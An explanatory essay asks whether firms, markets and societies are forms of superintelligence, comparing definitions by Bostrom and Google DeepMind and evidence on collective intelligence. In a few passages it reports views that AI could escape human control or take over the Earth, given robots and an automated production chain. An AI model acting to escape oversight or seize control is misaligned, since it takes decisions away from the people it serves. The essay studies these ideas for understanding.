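# Whether societies and institutions are forms of superintelligence, and whether AI would be independent of them

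## Two questions about societies, institutions and AI

In everyday use, superintelligence means a future artificial intelligence (AI) that far surpasses the best human minds at nearly every kind of mental work. Some writers think that companies, governments, markets, religions and whole societies have long been forms of superintelligence, or something close to it, and that AI is a late addition to these systems.

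Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told an audience at Harvard on 19 November 2025 that "superintelligence is already all around us: corporations, democracies, religions, cultures," according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. The abstract of the talk, on the page for Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* (2025), also lists markets. He gave the lecture again at Columbia on 1 December and urged his listeners to accept that "we are the superintelligence", the Columbia Data Science Institute reports.

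Weyl bases the claim on the fact that all these systems have capabilities that people lack on their own. One of his examples is kaizen, a method of continuous improvement that Japanese manufacturers adopted after the Second World War. No line worker can learn everything that goes into making a car, so someone has to guess which facts about the wider process each worker most needs. When the guess is right, workers improve their own step in ways that help the whole factory.

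Weyl also says that groups need common knowledge to work this way. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, every onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but the crowd can act on it only once a child laughs aloud and each person learns what the others have seen. Weyl thinks that governments and social media platforms can destroy common knowledge. As evidence, the Columbia account mentions research on Chinese government commenters who flood platforms with distraction, and studies in which Western users badly misjudge how far their political opponents tolerate violence. If he is right, a society can become less intelligent even while its members stay as clever and well informed as before.

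Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, shares Weyl's premise about society. In his essay *The Intelligence Age* (2024), he notes that people can do far more than their grandparents could, though their genes have hardly changed. He attributes the difference to what earlier generations built, and concludes that "in an important sense, society itself is a form of advanced intelligence". In a talk at Stanford the same year, he said more bluntly, "Society is an AGI as far as you can tell" (transcript of Stanford eCorner's *Smart AI and Society*, 2024). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the all-round ability of one person.

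Altman's reasoning is good evidence about where human capability comes from, but weaker evidence that society is itself intelligent. Something can make people more capable without being intelligent, as a ladder does when it helps someone reach a high shelf. Showing that society is an intelligence would require a further argument about what societies do as wholes.

Weyl and Altman also disagree about AI. Weyl sees it as one more way to map and extend human social relationships. Altman reserves the word superintelligence for a machine that does not exist yet, and Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, highlighted the passage of the essay where Altman suggests how soon it might arrive. At Stanford, Altman expected "things that are smarter than us" to add to the same "scaffolding" that past generations built. He holds both views, which suggests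 that a belief about society does not determine a belief about AI.

### Older versions of the claim

People compared institutions to artificial beings long before the computer. At the start of *Leviathan*, his 1651 treatise on government, Hobbes described the heart as a spring, the nerves as strings and the joints as wheels, and asked why we shouldn't say that a watch has an artificial life. By the same reasoning, he called the state an "artificial man" that people made for their own protection. He described it as bigger and stronger than a natural man, but did not say it was more intelligent.

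The statistician Cosma Shalizi updated the idea in a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). "The Singularity" is a predicted break in history, after which machines or altered humans would outstrip present people so far that nobody today can picture the result. Shalizi answered that the break has already happened and was over by the end of 1918: "we call it 'the industrial revolution'". He listed the features that believers expect and found each in the nineteenth century, including technical growth that even geniuses failed to predict, a fusion of people with machines, and vast inhuman systems of calculation and control (the self-regulating market and the modern bureaucracy).

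Shalizi, whom people cite in support of Weyl, presented the idea as a "semi-crank pet notion" and said that markets and bureaucracies "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". He was claiming that they are powerful, alien and indifferent to the people inside them, not that they think. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who did most to popularise the Singularity, rejected the historical parallel in the same year. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) expected creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and held that this would differ in quality from the Industrial Revolution and every other past technical advance. The comparison still has adherents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how machines might pass beyond human level, mentions Danzig's 2022 argument that bureaucracies and markets are a form of "artificial"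 intelligence.

### The basic terms

An institution is a lasting arrangement of rules and roles that coordinates many people, such as a firm, state, market or court. The economist Douglass North emphasized the rules. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), he defined institutions in 1990 as constraints that humans devise to structure their political, economic and social dealings. These constraints can be formal, such as laws and constitutions, or informal, such as norms and codes of conduct. Rules help explain how an institution can outlast everybody in it. When a judge retires, the court continues because its procedures remain and somebody else can take up the office. Weyl's "cultures" do not fit neatly alongside firms, states, markets and courts, since people can pass on a culture without any formal institution, and institutions can fail to pass one on.

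Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems as a group. *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of large societies of AI agents, offers a minimal definition based on work by Woolley and colleagues from 2010. Let fᵢ(x) stand for what member i achieves alone on task x, and let g stand for what the group achieves when its members interact in some pattern I. The group shows collective intelligence when

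g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

or in words, when the joint result beats the best member working alone. Suppose three proofreaders would find five, six and seven errors in a text if each worked alone. If together they find eleven, they pass. If together they find seven, they don't, however hard they all worked. Extra members guarantee nothing, because people who never read one another's work are in effect just so many separate workers.

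The paper also requires the group to manage without a hierarchy or protocol laid down in advance, a condition that suits its experiments better than it suits institutions. Courts and ministries consist largely of hierarchy and protocol, so anyone who applies the test to them has to drop that condition. The test is also easy to pass. Three proofreaders can pass it, though nobody would call them a superintelligence. Yet Weyl's stated reason, that corporations and religions do things people cannot do on their own, is close to this test. That reason supports the claim that institutions are collectively intelligent. Whether it also supports calling them superintelligent depends on how much better than people a superintelligence has to be, at how many things, and which people it is compared with.

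An AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its developers train it by running it on a huge set of examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit them. A language model takes in text, produces text in response, and does nothing between requests. An AI agent is a model together with software that lets it work towards a goal over many steps. It can search for information, run a program, look at the result and choose what to do next.

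Philosophers use "agent" more broadly. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) sets out Christian List's account, in which an agent is anything that has states representing how things are, states encoding how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings accordingly. This definition doesn't mention brains or computers, and List applies it to firms, courts and states.

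The word superintelligence has recently become more ambiguous. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order requiring US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the order changes the label but not the technologies that federal law covers, so in US government documents the term now includes ordinary software. In technology circles, it still usually means hypothetical systems that would surpass human intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

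A few writers seriously call existing AI superintelligent. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that computers now combine most human mental skills with a speed and memory no human has. RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* applies Weyl's idea to machines instead of people. It uses the term for the whole spreading population of models and agents, which together can do things that no single model can.

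### Why the questions are separate

Claims like Weyl's raise two questions. The first is whether institutions resemble a superintelligent machine closely enough, in abilities, goals and knowledge, to be called superintelligent in more than a figurative sense. The second is whether AI would be independent of society. Could AI systems keep operating without the people and institutions that build, power and repair them? If not, would that dependence keep them under human direction?

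An answer to one of these questions does not settle the other. Even if institutions are superintelligences that cannot exist without people, a machine superintelligence might be able to. A corporation needs people because it consists of its staff, directors and shareholders. A computer in a data centre needs technicians for the work they do, and it would run just as well if another machine could do that work. Somebody can therefore accept everything Weyl says about corporations and still not know whether machines could replace the technicians. That depends on robots, chip factories and power stations.

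Rejecting the comparison between AI and institutions also doesn't settle whether AI would depend on them. AI might be wholly unlike a firm or a state and still stop working if the electricity they supply fails.

In Smith's essay, AI can be superintelligent without being independent of human societies. He thinks AI is superintelligent now, and he bets that it could take control of the Earth today if it also had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and automation of the entire chain of production that makes AI. He concedes that he might be wrong. Whether or not he is right, the robots and the production chain are not part of intelligence. Independence doesn't require superintelligence either, since dandelions and rats survive and multiply without human help.

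Scepticism about superintelligence can also lead to the view that AI depends on societies and institutions. ITWeb's opinion article *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* doubts that anyone has settled what intelligence means. It lists the data centres, electricity, training data, human evaluators and people correcting errors behind an impressive AI result, and asks whether the praise should go to the model or to the arrangement that makes its performance possible. That is a fair question about credit, but a list of what AI relies on today does not show which items are replaceable, and the case for lasting dependence requires knowing that.

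"When we separate digital systems from people, we make them dangerous," Weyl said at Harvard. He argued that such systems lack the feedback that keeps a living system stable, and that they aren't useful because they have no place in production or in human participation. This is advice to engineers about what to build, and the warning makes sense only if they can at least partly separate the two. According to the Harvard Gazette, he supported it with an analogy to James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, which treats all living things and their environment as one self-regulating system. The analogy gives a reason to worry about separation but doesn't establish how far separation could go.

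### Four senses of "independent"

These debates are difficult partly because "independent" has at least four meanings, and a system can be independent in one sense but not another.

Origin concerns who made a thing. A woman who lives abroad and never calls home was still brought into the world by her parents. AI systems will always depend on people in this sense, even if AI agents one day design their own successors without help, because human engineers built the systems that came before them. Since this will remain true whatever AI systems do later, it is of very little use for predicting the future.

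Something depends on others for knowledge when it draws on what they learned. Somebody who cooks alone every evening from a grandmother's recipes relies on her, and on whoever taught her, even if all of them are dead. Altman's scaffolding is this kind of dependence, and a language model that has learned from human writing is highly dependent in this way. But recipes still work after the people who wrote them have died. To show that AI still needs living people for its knowledge, one would have to show that it needs new things they learn, or know-how that nobody has written down.

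Upkeep concerns who keeps a thing running. Present AI depends on people and human institutions for its electricity, repairs and replacement parts, much as a houseplant depends on someone to water it. Of the four senses, this is the one that engineering could most readily change, and two of the three things on Smith's list, the robots and the automated production chain, would change it.

Control concerns who decides what a thing does. A pet cat eats only what its owner buys but still goes where it likes. Senator Bernie Sanders had this sense in mind when he warned of AI "becoming independent of human control", in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. So did Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, whose post prompted Sanders's warning. Wang wrote that nobody should be content with a "handover" of society to AI. Such a handover could happen with human technicians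 still running the power stations, if AI decided what their work was for.

The American statute that the September order relies on defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of "human-defined objectives". A system that came to set its own objectives would fit that definition poorly, even if it still ran on power that people supplied.

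## What counts as superintelligence

Weyl calls corporations and democracies superintelligent because they can do things that no single person can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, agreed that organizations can do such things, but he defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. He wrote that companies and the scientific community do not meet this definition.

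His two reasons were that companies and the scientific community "are not intellects" and that they perform much worse than one human brain in many fields. His example was that nobody can talk in real time with the scientific community.

The claim that companies aren't intellects is hard to assess because Bostrom didn't explain what an intellect is. He left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious and what it would run on, allowing for a digital computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory. If a network of computers can be an intellect, having many separate parts doesn't rule something out, and showing that a network of people can't be one would take a further argument. His point about performance is easier to check, because people can observe how well a company converses.

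### Bostrom's 2014 book

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined the term again, as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Humans" could mean ordinary people or the most gifted ones. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), a critic of the book, quotes another of its definitions, which uses "the best current human minds" as the standard, and notes that Bostrom concedes it is vague. The choice of standard matters for groups because a local chess club that chose its moves by vote would beat most people but lose to the world champion.

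The book describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people do work that other animals can't. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and can improve by gaining members or organising them better. Bostrom thought that each form suits different tasks, but that any of them could eventually create the others.

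A collective does best at parallel tasks, which many workers can do at once. It gains much less on serial tasks, whose steps must follow one another. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to this chapter of the book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working ten times faster than normal would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. The guide suggests that a fast enough single mind could therefore match anything a comparable group can do. It responds to the advantage groups have in varied knowledge and approaches by suggesting that one fast mind could try different approaches at different times.

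AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI risk to newcomers, applied the three forms to corporations and concluded that they come closest to the collective one. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places simultaneously. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second a move, so corporations lack superhuman speed. The site argues that they also lack superhuman quality, because ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity would probably fail where Einstein succeeded. Nobody has tested this, and Einstein relied on geometry that earlier mathematicians had worked out. Still, the example makes it plausible that some problems can't be solved by adding more people.

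Collective superintelligence is the form that corporations come closest to, but they don't meet Bostrom's definition because it compares a system with groups that already exist. A system qualifies only if it vastly outperforms "any current collective intelligence or other cognitive system across many very general domains", and by "current" he meant the early twenty-first century.

This wording excludes every existing society as a matter of logic. Write P(S) for the performance of a system S. Then S is a collective superintelligence when

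P(S) ≫ P(C) for every current system C

where ≫ means "is vastly greater than". If S is itself a current system, then S is one of the systems it has to beat, and nothing vastly outperforms itself. Toyota can't vastly outperform Toyota, and present humanity can't vastly outperform present humanity. The argument uses no facts about how well firms, markets or states perform, so the exclusion is a stipulation and not a finding.

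Bostrom acknowledged that this threshold is relative. He thought that humanity's collective intelligence had grown by very large factors over prehistory and again over recorded history, and that its present level might approach superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago. By the same reasoning, a human society in 2300 might qualify as superintelligent by the standards of 2014, even without any thinking machines.

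Defining the threshold by what exists today makes sense in a book about what might be coming, since it picks out systems that would outperform everything we have now. But Bostrom uses two standards, comparing superintelligence in general with individual people and its collective form with present-day groups. If a machine of a certain ability would be important because of what it could do, an organisation of the same ability ought to be just as important. The collective threshold can't be used to tell whether such an organisation already exists, because it would exclude today's organisations however capable they were.

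### Google DeepMind's definitions

*From AGI to ASI*, written mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, also compares machines with groups of people, but hypothetical ones. The paper defines AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Existing AI already beats people at many tasks, so the first AGI would be superhuman at many too. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. That rules out AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

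"Superhuman" here means better than large groups of experts. As a rough benchmark, the paper uses tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010, including its textbooks. An ASI would reliably do better than they could, and would do the same tasks perhaps ten or more times faster. With 20,000 experts, the machine would have to beat the result of 200,000 person-years of work in about a year. The human side may recruit from the entire world population and submit its best answer, whether that comes from one brilliant individual or a team of the ideal size.

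The 2010 date is there because every useful invention raises the level of human performance that a machine would have to beat. An accountant, for example, can do more with a spreadsheet than with a paper ledger. Without the date, in the extreme case, no machine could ever outperform people, because they could build an ASI, give it the problem and count its answer as their own. According to the paper, experts with ten years and the technology of 2010 could not do that.

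The paper also considers a stricter definition, which it calls "human obsolescence". Under this definition, a system counts as an ASI if it scores virtually the same working alone as it does working with a large group of people, because the people then add nothing. This standard could be much harder to meet, because people who use AI might keep making useful contributions long after machines had overtaken any unaided group. The paper prefers its main definition, partly because the word "obsolescence" could mislead readers. Even if people could add no cognitive work to a system, they would still be needed to use it for results that people find worthwhile.

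The "score" in this test comes from a theoretical measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the paper's contributors, published in 2007. The Legg-Hutter measure treats whatever it assesses as an agent that acts in some environment and earns rewards for doing well. The agent's intelligence is its average performance over all computable tasks, meaning every task that a computer program could in principle simulate. In symbols,

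Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is a task, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected performance on that task. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the task, and the sum runs over all the tasks. Simpler tasks have shorter programs, so they count for more. A task that takes 10 bits to describe gets eight times the weight of one that takes 13, because 2³ is 8.

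Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for every task. The DeepMind paper uses the measure loosely, to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, with AGI some way along it and ASI well beyond. A continuum has no natural point where superintelligence begins, so any threshold is partly a choice.

Institutions score higher on this measure the wider the range of tasks they do well, so a firm that is superb at making cars gets credit for only a small fraction of all possible tasks. The paper suggests restricting the list to tasks of present and future human interest, but that would still cover far more than cars. The measure also assumes something that takes in information and acts on it as a unit. A firm fits this description fairly well, but it is much less clear what would count as an action by a market.

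### Four candidates

Applied to a large firm, a market, the scientific community and the whole of humanity, the definitions give different results.

| Candidate | Far better than the best humans in nearly every field (1998 and 2014) | Far better than every present system (collective form, 2014) | Better than ten years of work by tens of thousands of experts, and faster (ASI, 2026) | Adding people changes nothing (stricter test, 2026) |
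|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large firm | No. It is strong in its own business and weak elsewhere. | No, by stipulation. | No. At most it is about as large as the expert group, and it isn't ten times faster. | No. New recruits can bring new abilities. |
| A market | No. It sets prices and allocates goods, but it can't hold a conversation or write a proof. | No, by stipulation. | No. It can't attempt most of the tasks. | No. New traders can bring new information. |
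| The scientific community | No. It excels at research but not at most other things. | No, by stipulation. | Perhaps on some scientific problems, where it has more people and newer tools, but not on nearly all tasks. | No. New researchers can make new discoveries. |
| All of humanity | Disputable. It includes the best person in every field and beats that person where people can share the work. | No, by stipulation. | No. It has more people and newer tools, but it isn't ten times faster at nearly everything. | Yes, but trivially. There is nobody left to add. |

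Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community in 1998. The other answers come from applying each definition as worded. The stricter test is whether people still help the system, which makes sense for a machine because the people working with it are separate from it. Humanity's "yes" in the last column shows that the test doesn't suit systems made up of people.

Weyl could build a more promising argument on a remark in *From AGI to ASI*. The paper says that a system that only matched human experts, but did so across a broad set of tasks, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and ASI. The remark is about machines, but the same reasoning applies to groups of people. No single person is an expert at everything, whereas humanity has experts in every field that people have mastered, and a large university or conglomerate has experts in many. This breadth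 is the best reason to call institutions superintelligent, provided that their members' expertise counts as theirs.

### Versatility and borrowed skill

Benthall's LessWrong post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* argued that many organisations already have greater-than-human intelligence. It pointed out that economists routinely model organisations as having preferences, and that organisations are very effective at bringing about the outcomes they prefer. One commenter objected that effectiveness isn't enough, because intelligence in this debate meant "efficient cross-domain optimization power", the ability to reach goals in many different areas without using too many resources. A company that needs 100,000 employees to do ten times as much as one person is effective but inefficient.

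Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, had already told Benthall that organisations aren't versatile enough. He thought a superhuman intelligence had to equal or surpass people at just about every skill they use to achieve their goals, from proving theorems to manipulating other people and composing music. He accepted that some organisations are better than the median human at some things, such as digging oil wells, but thought an organisation that beat the best human, or even the median one, at everything humans do would be strange.

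Benthall replied that we should judge an entity only by the skills its goals require. An oil company has no use for symphonies, so its failure to write them shouldn't count against it. This standard is too easy to meet. A pocket calculator has every skill its purpose requires, and nobody thinks that makes it broadly intelligent. Another commenter raised the similar case of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could only play chess. People, by contrast, can learn entirely new activities, such as playing the flute, an instrument our distant ancestors never came across.

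Benthall had a better answer to the flute example. If an organisation needs a flute-player, he wrote, it hires a skilled one. Hiring would then be how the organisation learns, and it would be faster than the years of practice a person needs to reach the same standard. Muehlhauser replied that he had been stipulating a definition of intelligence and wasn't going to argue about it.

We sometimes credit organisations with their members' skills. People say that a hospital performs heart transplants, although its surgeons do the operating. If a surgeon leaves, the hospital can still offer transplants as long as it can find another. Under the DeepMind yardstick, the hypothetical human group can also submit the work of its best member, so it seems unfair to forbid a real firm to do the same.

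But some of what happens inside an organisation is mostly the work of individuals. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee may try to stop the thief at once, but the employee does all the quick thinking. The company contributed earlier, perhaps over months or years, by working out the procedures and incentives that put an employee there ready to act. The same applies to Bostrom's example of conversation. Someone who calls a company's helpline can have a conversation in real time, but only with a person who works there.

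Benthall also counted an organisation's computers as part of it. This makes it too easy for an organisation to count as superintelligent, because any firm could do so by installing a superintelligent machine, however its staff worked together. A comparison between institutions and machines has to fix which tools the institutions can use, as the DeepMind paper does with its 2010 limit.

Suppose a firm may count its members' skills as its own, but not the abilities of advanced AI. If it hires a flautist, it can play the flute only as well as the flautist does. Hiring can make a firm as good as the best person it can recruit, but Bostrom's definition requires it to be much better than the best people. Bostrom (2009) wrote in *Superintelligence* that all our inventions, theories and ideas have passed "through the birth canal of the human intellect". If so, a firm can hire the best thinkers, but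 to surpass them, its people must produce more together than the best of them could alone.

A firm could still outperform every individual if performance were averaged over many tasks, as in the Legg-Hutter measure. A firm that employed a first-rate flautist, surgeon and chemist would do better across the three fields together than any one person, even though it never outplayed the flautist. If the firm were instead compared with the best human in each field, as in Bostrom's comparison, it would only tie.

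## How far groups outperform their members

Groups outperform their best member by a lot at some kinds of work and only slightly at others, depending on whether members can divide the work and whether they make different mistakes.

### Dividing the work

Suppose a report takes one person 100 hours. One person has to do the planning and final editing, which take 10 hours, but any number of people can share the other 90 hours of research. Ten researchers would finish the research in 9 hours, so the whole report would take 19 hours, making it about five times faster. A thousand researchers would finish the research in about five minutes, but the report would still take just over 10 hours because of the planning and editing.

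Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. Engineers now call the rule Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Here s is the serial share of the work, which can't be divided among workers, and n is the number of workers. The speed-up can't exceed 1/s, however many workers join.

| Serial share of the work | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Upper limit |
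|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

These figures overstate how well large groups do, because the law leaves out the time workers spend meeting, explaining things and waiting for answers. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950. Fred Brooks, who managed a huge software project at IBM, concluded in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because the people already doing the work have to stop and train the newcomers.

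However, the law describes a job of fixed size, and large organisations take on larger jobs. If the report needed 10 hours of planning and editing but 10,000 hours of research, the serial share would be about 0.1%, and a thousand researchers would finish it about 500 times faster than one person.

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas about AI safety, gives airliner design as an example of a task at which corporations are strongly superhuman. The best airliner Boeing can design is probably far better than the best any one of its engineers could design alone.

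Part of the reason is that one person has too little time. If 2,000 engineers work for five years, they put in 10,000 years of work, or 250 careers of forty years each. A lone designer would also have to learn aerodynamics, metal fatigue, engines and flight software as thoroughly as specialists do. Engineers can divide the work because they agree early on how the parts will fit together. Once they settle where the wing attaches and what loads it must carry, one team can design the wing while another designs the body. Rocket makers work in much the same way.

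The wing, the engines and the software are each still only as good as their specialists can make them, but none of those specialists could design the whole aircraft. This is a clear case of a group far outperforming its best member, and it supports Weyl's claim about corporations much more strongly than a task at which a team does slightly better than one person. But this advantage depends on people being able to design aircraft in pieces.

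### Pooling judgements

When a question can't be divided among a group's members, as with a jury's verdict, the group can still gain by having each member judge the whole question and then combining their answers.

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem, which covers votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters make mistakes independently of one another, a majority is more reliable than a single voter and becomes more reliable as the group grows.

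Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a small improvement on 60%. With 11 such voters the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%.

The theorem also implies that majority voting makes a group less accurate than its members when each is wrong more often than right. If each of the 101 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, so asking one voter at random would be better. Even when voting helps, the group may not beat its best member. Someone who is right 99% of the time is more accurate alone than a group that is right 98% of the time.

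The assumption about mistakes is the hardest to satisfy, because people attend the same schools, read the same news and listen to each other. A second formula shows how much this matters when a group averages numerical estimates. Suppose that each judge's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors spread, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always err together. The variance of the average of n judges is

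σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If ten people measure a room with the same stretched tape measure, each will misread it slightly, some too high and some too low. Averaging their readings mostly removes these individual errors, but not the error from the stretch, which affects every reading. In the formula, (1 − ρ)/n stands for the individual errors and shrinks as the group grows, while ρ stands for the shared error and stays the same.

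If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.2, ten judges are only as accurate as 3.6 independent ones. A hundred are as accurate as 4.8, and no crowd can be more accurate than five independent judges. Weyl is probably right that groups need common knowledge to act together, but people who have all learned the same thing are also more likely to be wrong in the same way.

Groups can also collect many ideas and keep the best one. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas averages 100, with about two-thirds of them between 90 and 110. If quality follows the usual bell curve and people think independently, the best of ten people's ideas will average about 115, the best of a hundred about 125 and the best of a thousand about 132. Each tenfold increase in people brings a smaller gain.

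Somebody also has to recognise the best idea. When AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professional commentators at first thought one of its most admired moves was a mistake. A committee of Go players might well have voted that move down if a member had proposed it.

### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated chess player in the world, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to take part. Microsoft hosted the game, which went at about one move a day. The World team played whichever move got the most votes from visitors. Four strong young players, including the 15-year-old Irina Krush, published recommendations, and participants argued about the position on a public bulletin board. More than 50,000 people took part. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

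Arbital uses the game to support a thought experiment about a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010. The company could let its strongest player choose the moves, but it probably wouldn't play far above that player's level, so it would lose to the world champion.

Crowds are poorly suited to chess for several reasons. People can share the work of analysing a position, but every move depends on the moves before it, so they can't play different parts of the game at once. In a difficult position most voters may prefer the wrong move, and then adding voters makes the mistake more likely. Voters who simply followed Krush's advice added no independent judgement, however many there were.

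Kasparov's win doesn't show that the World team played worse than its best member, because he was its opponent. To find that out, we would need to know how Krush or another strong participant would have done against him alone. The team may have played better than any of its members would have alone, since it lasted 62 moves against the best player alive.

The result also reflects how the crowd was organised. Every vote counted equally, whether it came from a master or a beginner, and Kasparov could read the World's plans on the bulletin board. A team that gave more weight to its stronger players and discussed its plans in private might have done better, and one game is very little evidence. But the game does show that a crowd of more than 50,000 can lose to one exceptional person, which counts against the view that size alone makes a group superintelligent by Bostrom's definition.

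### Measuring the intelligence of groups

Aircraft design and chess are single tasks, whereas superintelligence means doing well across a very wide range of them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists commonly use a technique called factor analysis to estimate how far a single underlying quantity, known as general intelligence or g, accounts for this pattern. Typically, g accounts for 30–50% of the differences in scores across a set of tests.

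*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for the same pattern in groups of two to five people, in two studies with 699 participants altogether. In the first study, the researchers tested each person's intelligence and then had 40 groups of three work together for up to five hours. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. Each group then played draughts (checkers) against a computer.

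Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. A single factor, which the researchers called c, accounted for 43% of the differences in scores, and the next largest factor for 18%. A group's c score had a correlation of 0.52 with its result at draughts, and so accounted for about 27% of the differences in those results. The members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.18 with the result, and the cleverest member's intelligence had a correlation of 0.13. With 40 groups, the researchers couldn't distinguish either figure from zero.

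The second study used 152 groups, and c accounted for 44% of the differences. Its final task was to design a house, garage and pool with limited materials under strict building rules. The correlation between c and success was lower, at 0.28 according to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, so c accounted for only about 8% of the differences in success between groups. When 63 people did the task alone, their individual intelligence did predict their success, with a correlation of 0.33.

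If c doesn't depend mainly on how clever a group's members are, it might depend on how they treat one another. Across both studies, groups had higher c scores when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes (a correlation of 0.26). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower scores (−0.41, in the groups that wore devices to record who spoke). Groups with more women scored higher (0.23), largely because the women did better on the eyes test. That test may be a weak measure, though. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence*, many people score close to the maximum, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

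These results compare groups with other groups, so they don't show that groups outperform individuals. Even if every group did worse than its cleverest member would have done alone, c could still exist. A test of what working together adds would compare each group with the same number of people working separately. Three strangers in a laboratory for an afternoon are also very different from a company with formal procedures, archives and a hundred thousand staff.

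### The dispute over the group factor

In *Smart groups of smart people*, Bates and Gupta (2016) repeated the experiment in three studies with 312 people and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences in group intelligence, whereas Woolley and colleagues' combined correlation of 0.15 between c and the members' average intelligence implies about 2%. Bates and Gupta's highest estimate, from a statistical model that combined two of the studies, was effectively 100%, which would mean that c measures only the members' individual intelligence.

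Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalyzed data from six earlier samples and found that the general factor, c, explained very little of how groups performed on many of the tasks. The 2010 figures give this some support. In the first study, c shared about 74% of its variation with scores on the visual puzzles, but only 18% with moral reasoning and 14% with brainstorming.

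Credé and Howardson also suspected that the correlations were inflated because some groups made little effort and because the same people did every task. A group that isn't trying will do badly at everything, which makes its scores look consistent. A group with able members will tend to score well throughout, even if it has no special ability as a group. Credé told the World Economic Forum (2017) that teams are too complex for one general factor, because leadership, communication and decision-making skills all affect how they perform.

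Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that Credé and Howardson had misinterpreted the evidence and that the data didn't support their explanation, which was based on effort and ability. But they agreed that researchers needed better measures of collective intelligence.

A much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How a group worked together best predicted its collective intelligence, followed by its members' skill and then by who was in the group. The university's announcement, *Collective intelligence can be predicted and quantified, new study finds* (2021), said that how groups worked together was about twice as important as individual skill. Woolley was one of the researchers,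 and the result gives members' ability a larger role than her 2010 paper did, so the two sides are now closer.

But the analysis was not an independent check. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that the 22 studies came from the team's own work and used a single set of online tests. The analysis left out published studies by other researchers, most of which had reached different conclusions. An earlier review, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), found that researchers connected with Woolley had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had failed partly or completely. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect the relationships reliably, so some of the failures may have been due to chance.

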